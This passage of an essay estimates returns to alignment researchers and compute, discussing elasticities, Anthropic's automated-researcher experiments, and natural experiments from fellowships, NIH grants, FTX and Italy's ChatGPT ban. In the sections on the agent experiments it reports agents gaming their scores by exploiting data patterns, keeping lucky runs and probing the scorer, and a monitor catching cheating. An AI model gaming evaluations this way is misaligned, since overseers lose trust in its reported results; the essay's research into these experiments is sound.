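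Output per person has risen 1.5 times. If assistants made each person 1.5 times as productive, they explain the whole excess. Without them, twice as many people would have produced twice as much, and β, the elasticity of output with respect to headcount, is 1. If assistants instead doubled each person's output, the added researchers raised it only 1.5 times. β is then ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2, or 0.58, and returns to headcount are falling. For any gain g per person,

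β = (ln 3 − ln g) ÷ ln 2

The table applies METR's figures to this field.

| Source of the gain | Gain per person | β |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | 0.84 | 1.84 |
| Trial from August 2025, new developers | 1.04 | 1.53 |
| Trial from August 2025, returning developers | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Survey, value, lowest median | 1.4 | 1.10 |
| Survey, value, highest median | 2 | 0.58 |
| Survey, speed | 3 | 0 |

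At the top figure, doubling the staff would more than triple output even without assistants, while at the bottom figure the new researchers would have contributed nothing. The confidence interval for the returning developers alone gives a β between 0.90 and 1.71. For β to fall to 0.85, the top of the range economists find in other fields, assistants would have to make each person about 1.7 times as productive.

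The calculation also assumes that assistants help everyone equally and that the same people would have joined the field without them. Both assumptions are false for newcomers who could not have done the work without an assistant.

None of these studies measured alignment progress. The trials timed software tasks, the survey recorded opinions, and the company figures concern the development of more capable models. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, as Bot Mutiny reports.

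AI assistants could speed up alignment research more than they sped up the work in METR's trials, because many alignment experiments are short programs that one person writes from scratch, while the developers in the first trial were maintaining projects they already knew well. The gain could also be smaller, because alignment researchers often can't tell whether a result means what they hope, whereas programmers can usually tell whether their code works. Agents that carry out whole research projects alone also make it harder to separate the effect of compute from that of added researchers, since using compute to run more agents is something like adding researchers.

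For papers already published, submission dates are better evidence of AI's contribution than any of these estimates. Researchers had submitted all the papers in the 2025 conference count by May of that year, so they used tools no better than those that slowed down the developers in METR's study. Safety papers rose 15.5-fold between 2022 and 2025, while the estimated headcount doubled. Even if the survey respondents were right that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in spring 2025, dividing by two and then by 1.3 leaves a six-fold rise that neither more researchers nor better assistants can account for.

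Assistants can't explain much of the 2026 count either, because the last submission deadline for the papers it includes was in January. Their effect should be much larger in papers submitted later in 2026, so an analyst who adds those papers to the series will need to allow for it.

Chatbots may have helped earlier in ways that METR's trials would not have measured, for example by improving the English of researchers who speak it as a second language. But everyone in machine learning had access to that help, as they did to open weights, so it can't easily explain why safety's share of accepted papers rose.

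## Can the effects of researchers and compute be told apart?

Many of the calculations so far held compute steady while headcount grew. In practice the two often grow together, as they should at Resolution if its hiring goes well, so yearly totals aren't enough to separate their effects.

Better records would not fully separate the effects of researchers and compute, because each may contribute little without the other. Ten researchers studying how large models behave will get little done if they share one processor, and a team with no time to plan experiments has no use for a thousand processors. If a team gets more of both and doubles its output, the gain may come entirely from the combination.

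### How well can one replace the other?

The equation used earlier, with β for researchers and κ for compute, implies that doubling headcount multiplies output by 2^β whether a team has plenty of compute or almost none. Economists have a more flexible formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1−a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

As before, Y is output, L is headcount and C is compute. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much researchers matter, and ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ, expresses the same thing in terms of prices. If researchers become one per cent more expensive relative to compute, a team that wants the same output at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. Economists call the inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1,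 the function becomes the earlier equation with β = a and κ = 1 − a.

The table shows an invented team that starts with one unit of each input and an output of 1, with a at 0.5.

| σ | Output with twice the researchers | Output with 100 times the researchers | Output with twice of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 2 |
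| Perfect substitutes | 1.50 | 50.5 | 2 |

When σ is low, extra researchers soon run out of compute. At 0.5, a hundredfold increase in staff doesn't quite double output.

A low σ also makes it harder to divide the credit. At a σ of 0.5, doubling either researchers or compute alone adds 33 per cent, while doubling both adds 100 per cent, so a third of the joint gain can't be credited to either input alone. At a σ of 2, that share is only about 9 per cent.

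The value of a new hire also depends on how much compute the team already has per researcher. With σ at 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by 67 per cent if the team has four units of compute per researcher, but by only 11 per cent if it has four researchers per unit of compute. Two studies of different teams could therefore find very different returns to hiring and both be correct.

σ is hard to estimate from ordinary growth. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, or a σ of about 0.83, for research that improves AI software. Unlimited AI labour with fixed compute would then speed up progress at most about 30-fold, whereas at a σ of 1 the speed-up would have no limit. Yet in the invented team, doubling the researchers multiplies progress by 1.40 at the lower σ and 1.41 at the higher one, and no count of alignment papers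 is accurate enough to detect that difference.

### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI developers. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They had no measure of research output. Instead, they assumed that each company picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the amount of research it wants, so that its choices show how easily it can swap one for the other:

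ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r)

K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. As compute became cheaper relative to staff, the companies used more of it per employee, and σ measures how strongly they responded. The estimate of σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which implies that researchers and compute are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu's other version counts experiments rather than compute. A company that trains larger models may need larger experiments to learn something useful, so they divided research compute by the compute used to train models. In the regression, this means adding training compute as a control. The estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra staff add nothing without extra experiments.

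The versions disagree because a unit of computing became cheaper while an experiment at the largest scale became more expensive. Suppose computing falls to a tenth of its old price while the largest models come to need a hundred times as much of it. An experiment at the largest scale then costs ten times as much. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If compute got cheaper, they were buying more of it because of the lower price, which suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes. If experiments got more expensive and the companies still paid for them, they must have had trouble doing without them, which suggests complements.

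Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This especially weakens the version with experiments, because it makes the number of experiments the same in all 27 observations. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, so σ measures only how headcount moved with prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

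The higher estimate is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a compute price that accounts for better algorithms getting more out of the same chips. A value below 1 means researchers and compute are complements rather than substitutes, although Whitfill and Wu call their robustness checks qualitatively similar to the main results.

Better tools could bias both versions, just as they bias the return to alignment researchers. Whitfill and Wu note that if researchers become more productive for some unobserved reason, their wages may rise and each may use more compute, which would look like substitution.

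Either estimate applies to alignment research only if alignment teams choose their staff and compute at market prices. Many can't, because they receive compute as credits that they cannot spend on salaries, or are promised a share of a company's machines, as OpenAI's alignment team was in 2023. A university group with free credits may use a lot of compute per person even if compute is a poor substitute for people.

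Alignment experiments would also have to depend on model size in the same way as the companies' experiments, but this dependence will differ between agendas. Much interpretability research uses small, old models, so the version that counts raw compute seems to fit it better. The other version fits research on behaviour that appears only in the largest models. Nobody has estimated σ for either kind of work.

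### Scientists and buildings in Germany

Economists can measure the effects of the two inputs separately when something destroys one and spares the other. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses two such events at universities in Germany and Austria: the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists, and the Allied bombing of university buildings during the Second World War.

In the short run, losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, four times the reduction of 0.05 from losing 10 per cent of its facilities. The effect of losing scientists persisted in the long run, while departments that lost facilities recovered.

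These results don't imply that an alignment funder should favour salaries over compute by four to one, because ten per cent of a department's scientists and ten per cent of its buildings don't cost the same. The dismissed scientists also included some of the best in their fields, whose loss did particular harm, whereas many new alignment researchers are at the start of their careers. Physics and chemistry in the 1940s also needed far less equipment than much of today's science.

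The bombed departments recovered after they had rebuilt or replaced what they lost, so their recovery doesn't show that they could have managed without it. An alignment team that never gets enough compute is more like a department that never rebuilds.

*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) suggests that the kind of equipment matters. It examines about a hundred fires, floods and other mishaps at research institutions in Europe and North America, and compares 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. After the damage, the affected scientists published 16 per cent less on average, and their output had not recovered 20 years later.

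The lasting harm came from losing specialised equipment and materials that scientists had developed themselves. A fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, for instance, destroyed genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. For scientists who lost only equipment they could buy again, the harm lasted two years at most. Baruffaldi and Gaessler think this explains why the departments Waldinger studied recovered.

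Processors are equipment that anyone can buy or rent, so a team that loses access to them should recover quickly if someone pays for replacements. Alignment researchers also build specialised assets, such as datasets and models trained to misbehave in a known way, but these are files, which are easy to copy and hard to lose. The analogy therefore supports treating compute as the easier input to replace. It doesn't provide an estimate of σ, which would require knowing whether scientists contributed less in a department that had also lost its laboratories.

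### Two researchers and nine agents

The discussion so far assumes that researchers are people and compute is what they use. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which compute was used to run AI models that did the research.

Wen and colleagues set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The weak model is a stand-in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Progress on the problem has a simple score:

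performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The student is the strong model after training on the weak teacher's labels. The ceiling is the score the same model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 per cent of answers right and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student with 64.6 per cent has recovered 23 per cent of the gap, and one with 79.4 per cent has recovered 97 per cent. (The accuracies are invented.)

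The teacher and student were both open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and recovered 97 per cent. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model access, or $22 per agent-hour.

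The agents started with the researchers' working code for the earlier methods and ready-made functions for training and testing models. Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague research direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these directions soon converged on similar ideas and recovered a little less than three times as much as the humans. A few lines of human guidance therefore seem to have added roughly 30 percentage points, which suggests that human labour and compute were still complements for at least part of the work.

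The agents also worked far more hours. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid outside researchers in a later study, their time would have cost $16,800, so the human and automated efforts may have cost about the same. But nobody knows what the two researchers would have achieved with five more days and the agents' computing budget, so the experiment can't separate the value of the agents' ideas from the value of being able to try so many of them.

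Some agents tried to game the score. They exploited patterns in the data that let them ignore the teacher, kept the luckiest of many runs, and used the scoring system to work out answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, though they had put substantial effort into making the tests hard to cheat on. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries. The $22 an hour presumably doesn't include the human work of checking for cheating.

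The results were weaker on other problems. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, which was still about twice the human result. The second-best method recovered 75 per cent on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with Anthropic's own training systems. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say in their technical post that it had recovered 78 per cent of the gap, so the 97 per cent method may be untested at that scale. On Sonnet 4, the method improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. The team suspects that it adapted the method badly. Still, if results from small models often fail to carry over, researchers will need large experiments and the compute to run them, even if agents are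 cheap.

### The August follow-up

The next study addressed some of these weaknesses. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known alignment problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to get around a model's safeguards. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They looked for ways to train a small open-weight model to do better on three to five public tests without making it noticeably worse at general tasks.

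The agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the problem. Their best methods also worked on an unseen test and on models up to 4.7 times larger, so they transferred better than the April methods.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven problems. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, against an average of 20 per cent for six researchers. But it also says that the agents' method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed about two thirds of the gap.

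The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this makes the comparison indirect and that picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates the agents' success. Each attempt took about half an hour on one processor, or about 75 processor-hours in total. That is very little computing, but the human researchers didn't get it. The agents' advantage again combines more labour with more experiments.

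Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. This time, both groups did about equally well. All the agents first surveyed earlier research, which may have replaced the human guidance that helped in April. They also ran on a newer model. Either change could explain the result, and the study doesn't show which did.

In another test, agents running Claude Sonnet 5 had to train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours they closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This result is more encouraging for production models than the April trial. However, the agents were optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the final score, and it covered only the ten chosen problems.

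A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 produced a reported result. Human researchers had also chosen the problems and checked the tests beforehand. The study is good evidence that agents can search for methods once someone has built a trustworthy measure of success, but it provides little evidence about research that lacks such a measure.

### When compute buys labour

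Running one of the August agents cost about $4 an hour, not counting the processors for its experiments. One hour of a human researcher's time cost as much as 37 agent-hours. A team can now buy more research labour by spending more on compute, without changing its headcount.

The production function therefore needs at least three inputs. Whitfill and Wu's model already includes a version of this for a future AI that can fully replace a researcher. In simplified notation:

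L = H + M/m

H is the number of human researchers, M is the compute used to run agents, and m is the compute agents need to do one researcher's work. Only E, the compute left for experiments, should go into the production function as C.

Keeping the old definitions can produce a badly wrong answer. Suppose a team has ten researchers and ten units of compute, with equal weights and a σ of 0.5, so its output is 10. Its compute then doubles to 20 units, and each unit can run either experiments or agents that do the work of one researcher. If the team uses all 20 units for experiments, output rises to 13.3. If it uses five units for agents, it has the equivalent of 15 researchers and 15 units for experiments, and output rises to 15.

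Output rose by 50 per cent when compute doubled and the staff stayed the same, because the extra compute supplied both more thinking by agents and more experiments. Humans and agents still needed experiments as much as before. But an analyst who sees only headcount and total compute would conclude that experiments can replace thinking, because the first table shows the same rise for perfect substitutes.

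The formula for L overstates what today's agents can do, since it treats them as able to do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead divides AI research into many tasks that all need doing, some of which only people can do. Adding agents then helps less and less until AI can do more of the tasks. In Anthropic's experiments, the human tasks included choosing problems, building reliable tests and watching for cheating. If agents take over the search for methods, an additional researcher who is good at these human tasks could become more valuable, while one who mainly tunes known methods could become less valuable.

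Budgets could help separate the two inputs if organisations reported them in enough detail. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking compute as a share of research spending, because that share should rise as AI takes over work from people. But the share would also rise if a team just ran bigger experiments. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask AI companies to publish separate shares for people, data, experiments and running models that do research. Alignment organisations could report the same breakdown, ideally noting which compute they received free.

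For older papers, the simpler division works reasonably well. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, which they consider safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. In a data series that runs from 2019 to 2026, the compute figure therefore covers experiments at first, but near the end it also includes some research labour done by AI.

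## Can accidents of funding or access serve as natural experiments?

Economists learned more about laboratories from fires and bombings than from yearly totals, because the damage was unrelated to how good a laboratory's next idea was. Alignment research has had accidents too. Fellowships have narrowly rejected applicants, a major donor went bankrupt, and governments have cut off access to AI models overnight.

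An accident of funding or access can serve as a natural experiment if it is unrelated to how promising the research was, leaves some comparable researchers unaffected, and affects output only through the input being studied. The last condition fails if a donor's fraud costs a team its grant and also drives two members to leave the field in disgust, because the drop in papers then reflects more than the lost money.

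### Just above and just below the line

Suppose a funder scores 500 applications and pays for the best 100. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would mostly compare strong applicants with weak ones. But applicants 100 and 101 may differ by a fraction of a point, and a different reviewer could have swapped them. A method called regression discontinuity uses this. The analyst plots later output against the score, fits a line on each side of the cutoff and measures the jump between them:

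effect at the line = expected output just above it − expected output just below it

Funders often make exceptions, so some people below the line get money and some above it don't. The analyst then divides by how much the line changed anyone's chances:

effect of a grant = jump in output ÷ jump in the chance of getting the grant

If crossing the funding cutoff raises the chance of a grant from 20 to 70 per cent and raises output by half a paper, the grant adds one paper on average.

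The best-known study of this kind covers the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used every application for a standard NIH research grant from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent, which implies that applicants would have published about 14 papers in that time without it.

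Jacob and Lefgren think the effect is small because scientists compete for money from many sources, so those who lose one grant can often find another. The result therefore doesn't mean that a paper costs $1.7 million. For example, if a grant pays for four papers but three quarters of the losers find equally good funding elsewhere, the winners write four more papers than they would have with no money, and the losers write three more on average. Comparing the two groups would then show a gain of only one paper.

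The measured effect is still the right one for an applicant who wants to know what winning this grant would do for her, but it can be far too low for a funder who wants to know what more money would do for the whole field. When a rejected applicant gets a grant from a second funder, someone else may miss out on that funding, and that person appears in neither group.

How well this applies to alignment depends on how easily a rejected researcher can find other money. NIH applicants are mostly established scientists with long publication records. A newcomer to alignment in 2021 had few funders to try, so losing a grant could have ended the project. By 2026 there were more funders with far larger budgets, so the same comparison would probably show a smaller effect even if money were just as useful as before.

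The method also assumes that people near the cutoff are similar. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) provides some support for this. Among 102,740 funded grants with scores in the best 20 per cent, the score poorly predicted a grant's productivity. The study included no unfunded applications, but if reviewers can barely distinguish the 5th percentile from the 15th, they are unlikely to distinguish applications just above the cutoff from those just below it.

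### Near misses at alignment fellowships

Fellowships for new alignment researchers reject most of their applicants, so many applicants narrowly miss a place. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to the field, audited 17 of these programmes. None had published a comparison group, and those that discussed what would have happened without the programme only asked their participants.

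She proposes using the scores that programmes already hold. An analyst would check how many accepted applicants and near misses were working full time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, and how many had published. Both are usually visible online, so the analyst wouldn't need a survey. She notes that programmes should get consent or have another legal basis before reusing application data.

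MATS is the obvious place to start. It has released unusually detailed figures on its admissions. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 7,022 completed applications over five rounds, including 2,210 for summer 2026. After removing duplicates, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the summer 2026 group through the selection:

| Stage | Applicants |
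|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 |
| Went forward to the mentors | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 |
| Offered a place | 126 |
| Put on the waiting list | 63 |

A score decided most of the moves from the second stage to the third. In the main, empirical track, it gives 50 per cent of its weight to research skills, 35 per cent to technical ability and 15 per cent to soft skills. The cutoff on this score would make a poor natural experiment. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced in the regular way, so crossing the cutoff barely changed anyone's chance of a place. To estimate the effect of a place, an analyst would have to divide by that change, which is close to zero.

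Many applicants reached the mentors by other routes, such as a top result on a coding test or a match with a particular mentor's group. Neel Nanda, one of the mentors, ran his own selection process. Of his 14 trainees who had failed the second stage, eight still ended up on a mentor's list. Even the regular route had no clean cutoff. The 14 lowest-scoring applicants who advanced averaged 0.06, while 892 who did not advance averaged 1.78, so something besides the score must have decided many cases.

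The cutoff between the 126 offers and the 63 waitlist places is more useful because it determined who got in. But there were about 100 mentors, and each group ranked its own applicants, so there are dozens of separate cutoffs with only a few people near each. Mentors were also trying to choose the best person and may have known things about applicants that no score recorded.

MATS's selectors may not have been very good at predicting which applicants would do well. MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three earlier rounds. This makes it more plausible that applicants near the admission cutoff were similar, but the evidence has the same weakness as the NIH evidence, because nobody rated the applicants whom MATS rejected.

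Applicants who just miss one round may get into the next, or into one of the other 16 programmes in the audit. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that mentors ranked them at more than twice the rate of newcomers. Comparing fellows with near misses who later get a place makes the fellowship look less useful than it is, just as scientists who lose an NIH grant and find another make the grant look less useful.

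### What is missing from the alumni figures?

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety or security. To estimate how much of that is due to the programme, an analyst needs the same figure for applicants who nearly got in. If it is 75 per cent, the programme mostly selects people who would have joined the field anyway, but if it is 20 per cent, most of the alumni now in the field would not have joined without it.

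Surveys of alumni can't provide this number. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes (46 per cent) answered a survey, and 78 per cent of them were working on alignment. The share among all alumni could have been anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. Of the respondents, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, a figure that combines guesses with firm beliefs. Thirty per cent would have come without a stipend, and Thomas-Walters points out that people that motivated are the most likely to have entered the field on their own.

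Publications are easier to verify, and MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* counts them for each round. In a group about two years out of the programme, 26 of 42 fellows had since published, compared with 12 of 87 in a group about six months out. The extra time could explain the entire difference. Applicants who narrowly missed a place in the same round would have had as long to publish as the fellows, but the analysis follows only people who got in. Including those applicants would require data on the later careers of people on the waiting list, the ranked list from each mentor's group, and a record of who joined another fellowship or moved off the waiting list.

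Even with complete records, comparing fellows with near misses can overstate how many researchers a fellowship adds, because the two groups compete for the same jobs. Suppose 100 fellows and 100 near misses compete for 100 jobs in AI safety, and each group would get 50 without the fellowship. The fellowship makes its members more attractive to employers, so they get 70 and the near misses get 30. The comparison shows a gain of 40 percentage points, although the field has as many researchers as before. Thomas-Walters suggests asking employers whom they would otherwise have hired.

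Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that its main goal is to get talented people into the field faster, so whether they would have arrived eventually matters less. In the alumni survey, 10 per cent said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and another 14 per cent said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters answered that speed makes the comparison easier, since an analyst can look up how long people in both groups took to get their first job.

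Kidd had stronger objections to a commenter's suggestion that MATS admit one round of its best applicants by lottery. Mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and MATS believes it has too few years to waste a round. Both are real drawbacks of a lottery, but neither applies to looking up what happened to applicants MATS has already rejected.

Another commenter, who works on a similar programme, thinks near misses are the wrong people to study. His programme is run mostly for the best three of its fifteen participants, who may have more impact than the other twelve combined, and a comparison of applicants near the admission cutoff leaves those three out. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Nobody has evidence on which of these points matters more. But a funder deciding whether to pay for 20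 more places would be adding people near the cutoff, so she can use the comparison whichever commenter is right.

### How many near misses would it take?

Small groups differ by chance, so a study of one fellowship could easily miss a real effect. Let p₁ be the share of fellows who work in AI safety eighteen months later and n₁ their number, with p₂ and n₂ for the near misses. The smallest gap that a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about

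2.8 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

The table assumes that half of the near misses end up in the field anyway.

| Comparison | Fellows | Near misses | Share of fellows needed for a detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small programme | 15 | 15 | 91% |
| The 20 people closest to the line on each side | 20 | 20 | 88% |
| All MATS offers and waiting-list places, summer 2026 | 126 | 63 | 71% |
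| Many programmes together | 1,500 | 1,500 | 55% |

With everyone from the summer 2026 round included, the fellowship would have to raise the share from 50 to 71 per cent for the comparison to detect an effect. If a third of the people on the waiting list joined another fellowship that helped them just as much, the comparison would show only two thirds of the true effect, so the true effect would have to be about 31 points. Both figures count everyone on either side of the cutoff as a near miss. The method requires using only people close to the cutoff, which would exclude most of the sample.

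Detecting an effect as small as the 7 per cent found at the NIH would take about 3,200 people in each group, or more than 25 rounds of MATS offers, if the standard deviation of paper counts is as large as their average. A first fellowship may well have a much larger effect than one more grant to an established professor. But if a study of a single round found no significant difference, the programme could still be either useless or very good.

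Small samples have also limited funding studies in other fields. In *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists*, Saygitov (2014) studied a Russian grant competition in medicine that 24 of 149 junior applicants and 22 of 41 senior ones won. With groups of these sizes, a study can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.6 standard deviations among junior applicants and 0.9 among senior ones. Saygitov combined the results with those of similar studies from other countries. Alignment fellowships could likewise pool data on their applicants, though the pooled estimate wouldn't show which programmes work.

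### Grants chosen because they succeeded

Funders more often defend their grants with success stories. Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who choose what to fund. In 2023 four of them gave $143,000 to help start Timaeus, a nonprofit that later merged with Resolution and shared in its $160 million grant. Manifund values its early stake at $7.6 million, which is 53 times the original sum and more than the $5.2 million it has spent on regranting in total. It argues that because giving is "hits-based", a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme.

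When most of the value comes from a few grants, a donor can sensibly value the portfolio by adding up the successes, even if the average grant fails. But a success counts only to the extent that the grant caused it. Taking Manifund's valuation as given, the Timaeus grant justifies the cost of all Manifund's regranting only if there was at least a 68 per cent chance that Timaeus would have come to nothing without the grant. A 2 per cent chance would be enough to justify the $143,000 grant by itself. That is easy to believe, but a 68 per cent chance needs evidence that an account of Timaeus's success can't provide.

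Timaeus also features in MATS's account of its own impact. Its co-founder Jesse Hoogland told MATS that something like its research agenda would probably have existed anyway, but that the team had probably sped it up by more than a year. Apollo Research appears in both MATS's and Manifund's accounts. Its head, Marius Hobbhahn, said it would not exist without MATS. Manifund lists its $335,000 in funding for Apollo among its successes, though it concedes that Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere. If a new organisation needs both training and money, each supporter can correctly say that it made the difference, but adding up their claims counts the organisation twice.

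The valuation is also weak evidence about research because it rises when another funder gives Timaeus more money, so it measures how much grantmakers believe in the team. They may be right, but Resolution only received its grant in July 2026, so it is too early to tell.

Manifund also publishes a list of every grant its regrantors have made, including those that led nowhere, which removes some of the selection bias. But the list leaves out projects that regrantors considered and turned down. Without those, nobody can tell whether a regrantor's grants helped projects succeed or went to projects that would have succeeded anyway. Manifund lists taste among the qualities of a good regrantor, so skill at choosing projects could explain some of the successes.

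### The collapse of FTX

Bankruptcies have an advantage over fellowships as natural experiments because the researchers who lose funding aren't chosen by merit. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its founder's charitable fund, which had supported AI safety, could no longer pay grants it had promised, even though no reviewer had judged the research less promising.

The collapse affected people who were still waiting for money. Researchers who had already received their grants from the same fund would be a natural comparison group, since the same grantmakers had selected both. An analyst could compare how each group's output changed after November 2022.

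OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX collapsed, which could bias a comparison between researchers who lost FTX grants and researchers with other funders. If the release helped both groups equally, the difference between them would stay the same. But suppose FTX's fund had favoured people who worked on language models, and ChatGPT raised their output by three papers more than it raised the comparison group's. Both groups wrote ten papers before the collapse. Afterwards the comparison group wrote 16 and the group that lost its grants wrote 14, so losing the grants seems to have reduced output by two papers. With their grants, the second group would have written 19, so the loss actually reduced their output by five.

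Comparing only the fund's own grantees reduces this problem, but grantees who had already been paid had reason to fear that the bankrupt company's lawyers would demand the money back, and some may have stopped spending it. If so, the collapse also harmed the comparison group, and the difference between the groups would understate the harm.

Other donors could also replace the lost grants. If they funded the best projects first, the researchers still without money a year later would be weaker on average than everyone who lost a grant, and comparing them with the paid grantees would exaggerate the effect of the money. An analyst can avoid this by keeping everyone who lost a promised grant in the affected group, even those who found another donor. The analyst would then estimate the effect of losing that particular grant when other donors exist, as Jacob and Lefgren did.

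The number of safety papers at the three big conferences kept multiplying after 2022, so nobody could detect the effect of losing a major donor in field-wide totals, let alone measure it. The comparison would need a list of the people waiting for money from FTX on the day the company failed and how much each was waiting for, matched to what each person published later.

### Italy without ChatGPT

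Access to a tool, like funding, can disappear suddenly. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and it lifted the ban about four weeks later. The ban was close to an ideal natural experiment, because programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access and the regulator's decision had nothing to do with productivity.

Economists studied it using public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They reached three different answers.

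*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), finished while Italy's ChatGPT ban was still in force, compared over 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the ban, Italian programmers became about 50 per cent less likely to release new software versions. Only about 2.4 per cent of them released anything on a normal day, so the absolute drop was small. The effect appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and it disappeared within days. It was also the only statistically significant result among the 16 main estimates, which covered different users, measures and dates, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

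Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this result in a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two working days. They attribute this to beginners having lost time to ChatGPT's mistakes before the ban.

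*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, following 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered output by 6.4 per cent, and novices' output gained most from having it.

Two careful studies of the same ban disagree about whether ChatGPT helped beginners or held them back. The sixteen-week window seems better suited to software than the four-day one, since a project takes weeks and four days may mostly capture people rearranging their work. But a longer window also leaves more time for other events to affect one country and not another. The studies also used different measures and comparison countries, so we can't tell which choice produced the disagreement.

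The main reason to treat all of these numbers as underestimates is that programmers in Italy had substitutes. They could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, or reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky found some evidence that more people turned to such workarounds. Bonabi and colleagues tested for them and concluded that they were unlikely to have changed the results much.

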